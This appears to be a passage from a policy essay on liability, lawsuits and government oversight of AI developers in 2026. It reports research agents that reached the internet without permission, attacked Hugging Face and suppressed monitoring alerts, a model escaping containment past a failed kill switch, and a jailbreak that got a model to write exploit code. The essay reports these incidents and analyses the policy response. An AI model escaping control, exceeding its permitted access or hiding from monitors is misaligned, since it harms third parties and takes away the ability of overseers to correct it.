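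A negligence claim would depend more on what OpenAI's staff knew and did beforehand. Agents first got onto the internet without permission on 26 May, and an internal team noticed unauthorised access and messages around that time. But the leaders who dealt with an outage in early July didn't know how significant those messages were. OpenAI rebuilt the affected system and resumed the tests, and the agents got back online on 8 July.

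OpenAI's technical report also concludes that safeguards the company already used in its public products would have detected the incident. This looks bad for OpenAI under the barge formula, since it had already built the precaution. OpenAI could reply that it had to relax some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. That is a good reason not to block the agents' requests, but a weaker reason not to monitor them.

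OpenAI says "no human directed" the attack. That might matter in a criminal case, because American hacking law requires intent. It matters much less for negligence, which depends on whether the company took reasonable care when it set up and supervised the test.

The independent investigation can't settle that question. Its agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage and the planned fixes, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The investigators took no payment, though they used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that some judgement calls in drafting were affected by their awareness that a harsh process might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, but they stand by their conclusions.

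OpenAI locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible, restricted its research systems' internet access, and used more computing to monitor models' written reasoning. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported in August that the company had stopped some training while it introduced new security rules.

Despite these changes, another research model escaped from a restricted training environment on 20 September, and a kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Eight days later, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document their safety case before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training in which the first agents had started exchanging messages. By November the company was monitoring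 every internal use of its models that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

OpenAI made the first changes before any state had sued over the attack, so it is hard to attribute them to liability. Embarrassment and the staff's own alarm may explain them just as well.

### California's lawsuit

State officials began demanding answers within weeks. A coalition of attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August, and the Alabama Attorney General (2026) followed with a subpoena. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November.

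Bonta's two main claims are that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, which would break the state's unfair competition law, and that its testing is a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with rights that everyone shares. Classic examples of a nuisance are a blocked road or a polluted river, but states have also brought nuisance claims against makers of lead paint and opioids. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

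Neither claim requires proof of physical injury. This helps the state because nearly everyone the tests endangered lost nothing and so couldn't sue for negligence. A court order could also change how OpenAI runs its tests before a worse accident happens, so the case is partly a form of oversight.

California Attorney General Bonta writes in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and answered his subpoenas with little more than public information and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has identified, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports. OpenAI has a point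 about being singled out, since Anthropic and Meta have disclosed escapes too. Courts treat common practice as evidence of reasonable care, but they also recognise that a whole industry can be careless.

The two sides disagree about how OpenAI learned that it had lost control. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims that it found out only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. In its August account, OpenAI wrote that its own security alert led it to the agents on 19 July and that it then notified Hugging Face. Unlike a voluntary report, a court can require documents and sworn testimony to settle such a dispute.

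The case gives mixed support to the argument for a few accountable developers. OpenAI lost control of the main model even though it had kept the model private and had never planned to release it. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests. But OpenAI was a known company with records to examine and money to pay damages. If a stranger had launched the same attack with a downloaded model, Hugging Face might have had nobody to sue.

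The lawsuit could also make developers less candid, just as legal risk discourages voluntary audits. Bonta's evidence includes OpenAI's own October announcement that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts. American aviation law partly solves this problem by keeping official investigators' conclusions about the cause of a crash out of damages suits, while still letting victims prove the underlying facts. Legislators could protect independent investigations of AI incidents in the same way.

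### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiries

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is also investigating. In October, the CBS News article *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported that the agency was looking into possible consumer protection violations and had reportedly asked for documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, according to Axios, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

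Deception is easier to prove than unfairness. If a company promised constant monitoring and didn't provide it, the FTC has to show that the promise was misleading and mattered to customers. To prove unfairness, it has to show a likely and substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. Unfairness is harder to prove when the direct victim was another company.

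The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act. It can get an order, often lasting 20 years, and then seek more than $50,000 each time the company violates the order. Such an order could be an effective way to supervise a developer that has broken its promises. But developers may respond by promising less, as they can under the state disclosure laws.

### Who answers for a modified open-weight model?

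Suppose a company publishes a model's weights, a stranger removes the safeguards and uploads the modified model, and a criminal uses it to lock a clinic's records. The clinic can't find the criminal, and the stranger has no money, so the clinic sues the company.

The company would argue that two other people's deliberate acts caused the harm. American courts often accept this defence, but not when the defendant should have foreseen those acts. Stripped versions of popular models appear so routinely that a developer could hardly claim not to have foreseen one. The case might then depend on whether publishing the model was reasonable, given what tests of a stripped version had shown.

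The clinic would also have to prove that the harm would not have happened without this model. Tse and colleagues point out that developers can't trace misuse of a published model to its source, and the criminal might have succeeded with another model.

*Responsibility follows control* proposes dividing responsibility according to who controlled each decision. The developer would be responsible for training, testing and release; the hosting site for what it tells people about a file's origin; the product builder for what the system can access; and the user for deliberate misuse. Many American states already divide liability in a similar way when a bar serves a visibly drunk customer who then causes a crash, since both the bar and the driver can be liable. The principle is fair because it holds people responsible only for what they can control. But it doesn't guarantee that victims are compensated,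 because nobody can find the person most to blame for the attack on the clinic.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it becomes liable as a manufacturer. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. It's unclear whether this exemption covers a company that gives away a model to attract paying customers for its other services. The directive compensates individuals, not businesses, so it probably wouldn't help the clinic.

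Making developers strictly liable for everything people do with a published model would have perverse effects. A rich company such as Meta would probably stop publishing, while a small laboratory with few assets could carry on because it had little to lose. Compulsory insurance would make the small laboratory pay for the risk too. But an insurer can't inspect thousands of modified copies, and if no insurer would offer cover, the requirement would amount to a ban on publishing.

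### What insiders can reveal

If a company ignored its own safety policy, outsiders would struggle to find out, but some employees would know. Whistleblower laws forbid employers from punishing people for reporting certain kinds of wrongdoing to certain recipients.

California's SB 53 protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may go to the attorney general, federal authorities or a manager if they reasonably believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. An engineer in another department gets less protection, because California's general whistleblower law covers reports of suspected lawbreaking but not of dangerous decisions that are legal.

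Anthropic's framework would extend protection to contractors and forbid contracts that stop people from reporting to the authorities in good faith. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill to protect AI workers who report security vulnerabilities or violations.

Two resignations in autumn 2026 show how much employees can say in public. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* reported that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

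These were opinions, which people can generally express without revealing secrets. To prove them, a former employee might need to publish test results or internal messages, which confidentiality agreements usually cover. The public therefore gets a warning from a well-informed person but little evidence for checking whether it is right.

Since 2016, federal law has let people disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected crime or other violation. Someone who knew that a published safety report was false could take the evidence to the attorney general, but that law wouldn't protect them if they gave the same documents to a newspaper.

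In May 2024 Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Under those terms, a remark like Robinson's could have cost a former employee a large sum. OpenAI abandoned the policy after the report.

Whistleblower protection would probably not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody is reported to have silenced the team that noticed the agents' messages in May, but the warning didn't reach the people who needed it. SB 53 requires large developers to pass internal reports to their officers and directors at least once a quarter, but the agents broke into Hugging Face less than seven weeks after they first got onto the internet.

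## What happens when the government misjudges or misuses its power

Governments, like developers, can be careless or self-interested. In 2026 the US government forced one company's newest models offline over a flaw that may have been trivial, blacklisted the same company after a contract dispute, and reportedly asked developers to pause a line of research. Officials had no law written for frontier AI, so they used laws written for other purposes or asked developers to comply.

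### Eighteen days of export controls

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It also released Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to vetted partners. Before the launch, Anthropic had worked with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers, who spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

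Amazon researchers then got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* reports that Amazon took its concerns to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was already following Mythos because large banks planned to use it. Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, but Amodei resisted, according to a Politico report that Bove (2026) cites in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

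The Commerce Department's order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, and Axios' sources say Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The order barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. American export rules can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

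The government said it feared that hostile users could get past the safeguards. Its letter gave no details, and Anthropic says officials described their evidence only verbally. Anthropic replied that the reported jailbreak essentially meant asking the model to read code and fix its flaws, which defenders do every day. It also warned that recalling models over such narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly every new release in the industry.

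Anthropic later repeated the Amazon test on other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that GPT-5.5, Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 and the older Claude Opus 4.8 found the same flaws, and that every model tested could produce the same exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the suspension took almost no capability away from attackers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's CAISI agreed that Anthropic's safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

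On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", about 100 organisations, while Fable 5 stayed offline. Wingrove and Metz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that it was unclear what Anthropic had to do in return. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day with its new, stricter filter. Anthropic promised to give the government expanded early access to its most capable new models, staff to help test them and computing power for joint research.

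The public accounts leave out what standard the officials applied, how they chose the 100 organisations, and whether anyone in government had checked what older models could do before the order went out.

### What the suspension showed

Supporters of closed models can fairly say that the off switch worked. If the jailbreak had been as dangerous as officials feared, Anthropic would have cut off every attacker within hours, which nobody could have done with a downloaded model.

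Open-source advocates can just as fairly point out that one unexplained letter cut off a product that Anthropic says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Some of those users were defending computer systems against attack. Nextgov reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive systems, was using Mythos 5 and was among the organisations affected. The head of one security company complained to Nextgov that the controls restricted only organisations that "desperately need to test their systems and code". That is an exaggeration, since attackers also lost access to Fable 5, but attackers could go back to an older model that found the same flaws.

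The order also affected a competitor. Later that month, at the administration's informal request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to government-approved partners. It said it did not want such reviews to become the long-term default. The request makes it less likely that officials were simply pursuing a grudge against Anthropic. But OpenAI may not have felt free to refuse, having just seen a rival's models go offline.

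Some critics blamed Anthropic. Yann LeCun accused Amodei of "ridiculous fear mongering", according to Just Security. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, said that Anthropic had invited far-reaching controls, though he considered the order a significant escalation. Anthropic had repeatedly warned about its own models and should have expected officials to take the warnings seriously. But it had asked for a blocking power that depended on evidence from outside tests, and the government used a different power without publishing any evidence.

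### The Pentagon's blacklist

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It said Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible.

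According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days on 24 February 2026 to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and bar it from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because they imply that Anthropic is both a danger to national security and essential to it.

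Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products and called it a "radical left, woke company". Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning, the Pentagon official who had written the memo justifying it emailed Amodei about the contract, saying "I think we are very close here."

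The Pentagon has a serious argument that a commander can't let a supplier decide, during an operation, which lawful tasks its software may perform. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling in Anthropic PBC*, argues that a military supplier creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. The Pentagon also claimed that Anthropic had wanted officials to call for permission whenever they needed an exception to its restrictions. This is a good reason to buy from another supplier, but a poor reason to stop a company that makes army boots from using Claude to write its advertisements.

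The Pentagon had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results.

| | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic challenged | The public orders by Trump and Hegseth, and the designation under a military procurement law | The designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
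| Result | For Anthropic on most claims, 27 August | For the government by 2–1, 25 September |
| Main reason | The government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism and given it no chance to respond first | The Pentagon had adequate grounds for finding a national security risk |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government's entire justification was a four-page memo. The government mainly feared that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But Anthropic showed that it could not access a model after delivering it to the Pentagon, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The government's remaining argument was that it didn't trust Anthropic, partly because of what the company had said to the press.

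Two of the three appeals judges gave more weight to the model's opacity. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Katsas later wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), which concluded that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its decision, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The third judge, Karen Henderson, dissented. She had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" at the hearing (Whitford, 2026).

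All frontier models are somewhat unpredictable, so if unpredictability and distrust are enough to justify exclusion, a Defense Secretary could exclude almost any AI company after an argument. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology industry association CCIA, objects that the ruling widens the meaning of "supply chain risk" and leaves contractors uncertain.

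On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 20 November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it. Judge Lin ruled against the much wider ban, though Axios, in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), expected the government to appeal.

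### The reported request to pause cryptography research

On 2 December 2026 the NSA and two other federal bodies warned that American AI companies had made discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in use, the mathematics that protects online banking and private messages. The next day The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. The NSA had made the request weeks earlier, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

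Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). Their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. They had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, had restricted access to the findings, and would not publish their methods.

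The statement didn't mention a pause. It cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. On 6 December, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the administration had asked for a pause and that it was unclear whether every company had agreed. Two days later, the NSA said it wasn't slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). It is still uncertain exactly what the agency asked for and what the companies did.

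A short pause could be sensible, because spies who stole a method for breaking common encryption could read a great deal before everyone replaced that encryption. But the NSA has a conflict of interest in making this decision, because it breaks codes as well as protecting them, and a flaw is useful for spying only until people fix it. The WannaCry attack of 2017, which disrupted British hospitals, used a Windows exploit that the NSA had reportedly kept secret for years before someone stole it.

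This time the NSA did warn the public, sooner than the companies had expected, and it published advice on switching to the newer standards. But its warnings were hard to interpret. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) points out that the NSA's notice described "a significant threat", while three agencies said in a joint statement the same day that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. The companies' statement didn't name the affected algorithms either, so a bank can't use it to decide which systems to replace first.

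VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" but considers the government's overall approach smart and proactive. Outsiders cannot tell a well-founded rejection from a favour to a competitor, even if every rejection was justified.

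### Favouritism, ignorance and surveillance

Just Security describes a widespread suspicion that senior officials choose favourites for personal and political reasons. The Pentagon dispute supports this suspicion, because a judge found that the government had retaliated against a critic. The evidence from the Fable 5 case is weaker. Amazon hosts Anthropic's models and develops its own, but the public record doesn't suggest that it raised the alarm in bad faith. Still, the next company to call a cabinet secretary about a rival's model might do so for commercial reasons, and officials have no published procedure for checking its claims.

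A lack of expertise can cause harm even when everyone is honest. Anthropic tested the Amazon report by giving other models the same task and comparing the results, which a competent agency could probably do in a day or two. An official who sees a model find a flaw on request will naturally be alarmed if they don't know that much weaker models can do the same.

One worry is that governments can use AI to watch people. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance was only a term in a contract, and the company couldn't see or stop what the Pentagon did with Claude. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. Only laws on surveillance can prevent this kind of use. Open models wouldn't prevent it, since a government can download one and use it without asking anybody.

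The second reason is that overseeing a closed service can expose its users. Anthropic began keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and a government might demand those records. An order to exclude foreign nationals adds to the pressure for identity checks, because a service can't comply unless everyone proves their nationality. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to consider controls for evaluating users' nationality.

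### Testing the proposed protections

People who want the government to be able to block frontier AI systems usually propose limits on that power. These episodes give some idea of how well those limits would work.

Published criteria would have helped most with Fable 5. If officials could suspend a model only when a jailbreak gave attackers a dangerous ability they couldn't get from existing tools, the Amazon report would have failed that test, on Anthropic's account. Anthropic's proposed list of violations would have protected Fable 5 even more, though it might also have stopped officials from acting if Amazon had discovered something far worse.

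Written criteria don't guarantee that officials will follow them. The military procurement law already defined a supply-chain risk in terms of sabotage or subversion by an adversary. It also required the Secretary to determine in writing that less intrusive measures weren't available. Hegseth stated this in his determination, but Judge Lin found nothing in the record about which measures the Pentagon had considered. The criteria didn't prevent the designation, but they gave her a standard for reviewing it.

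Equal treatment means officials treat models with the same abilities alike. Under this rule, the government would have had to respond to the Amazon report by either suspending GPT-5.5 and several older Claude models along with Fable 5 or leaving Fable 5 alone. Officials facing that choice would probably have looked at the evidence more carefully. For open models, equal treatment would have to mean equal testing before release.

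Time limits on suspensions make it safer to act on weak evidence. Suppose a jailbreak report has a 2% chance of being serious, testers need three days to check it, and a serious flaw left open for those three days would cause $10 billion of harm. The expected harm from leaving the model available is $200 million. If a suspension costs the developer and its customers $40 million a day, three days cost $120 million, so it makes sense to suspend the model during the check. But if the testers then find that older models can do the same thing, extending the suspension to 18 days would cost another $600 million without preventing any harm.

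If an order lapsed after a few days unless officials produced evidence, the government could react quickly without leaving a mistake in place for long. This rule would not have ended the Pentagon dispute, because Hegseth would presumably have renewed the designation, but he would have had to justify it again.

Courts have been slow to review the government's actions, though fast review seems an obvious protection. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic went to the appeals court on 9 March and the judges agreed to speed up the case. They still took 200 days to rule, 11 times as long as the export controls lasted. In April they refused to suspend the designation while they considered it, because they thought the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" mattered less than interfering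 with the military's choice of AI during a conflict. Judge Lin gave temporary relief sooner, blocking parts of the ban in March.

Anthropic might have had even less success challenging the export controls. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions made under it from the usual law on challenging agencies in court, though a company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution. Anthropic chose to negotiate, and Bove suggests that one reason to stay on good terms with the administration was that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. A court deadline helps only companies willing to sue. Anthropic's option of making the agency itself go to court would avoid that problem.

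An expert agency would address the problem of ignorance. Helen Toner told Axios that the government needs a technically capable agency that can engage deeply with companies on how they test models and manage risks. The difficulty is finding the experts. VandeHei thinks the NSA is the only federal agency with the staff and skill to attack the best models in tests. CAISI would be a more natural regulator because it isn't a spy agency, but it would need many more people. Expertise also doesn't help if officials ignore it, and the department that suspended Fable 5 already included CAISI.

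Separating buyers from regulators would have helped most in the Pentagon dispute. Judge Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its own AI supplier. If its power had ended there, Anthropic would have lost a contract worth up to $200 million but not faced a ban on dealings with every military contractor. Congress made a similar separation in 1974, when it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission partly because it was both promoting nuclear power and regulating its safety.

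Complete separation would waste the NSA's skills, and the agency would still use the models it tested. A reasonable compromise would let NSA staff run the tests and report their findings, while a civilian agency with no contracts to negotiate would decide whether to block the model. The civilian agency would record its reasons, and an inspector general with the necessary security clearance could read the secret parts.

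### Why inaction doesn't keep the government out

The events of 2026 suggest that officials will intervene even if Congress doesn't give them a power to block models. In June, they suspended two models within hours, without a statute on frontier AI. Axios wrote that the government had the power and the willingness to stop a model, but no clear answer on who should decide or what evidence they needed. People who distrust officials often conclude that Congress shouldn't grant a blocking power at all, but refusing to legislate hadn't prevented the suspensions and had left officials without statutory limits.

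This is a good argument for a statute, but a statute that only created a new power would leave the old ones in place. An official who found its evidence requirements inconvenient could use export controls again. Congress would have to make the new procedure the only way to force a model off the domestic market, and bar officials from getting around it with export controls on foreign users or threats about government contracts. None of the main proposals in Congress is reported to include such a rule.

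Informal requests are harder to control, because a company that agrees to one has no order to challenge. The NSA's reported request and OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 are both examples. Congress could require that when officials ask a company to delay, withdraw or restrict a model, they do so in writing and send a copy to an oversight committee within a week. The government could publish the request once disclosure would no longer help an attacker. Officials could still ask for a pause in an emergency, but they would have to explain it to someone outside the administration.

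A government determined to punish a company may abuse a statutory power too, but a detailed law gives the company more grounds to challenge it. In its San Francisco case, Anthropic could argue that the Pentagon had stretched a definition in the law and skipped required steps, and it won on those points as well as on free speech. When the Commerce Department's letter arrived, Anthropic could only ask what the evidence was.
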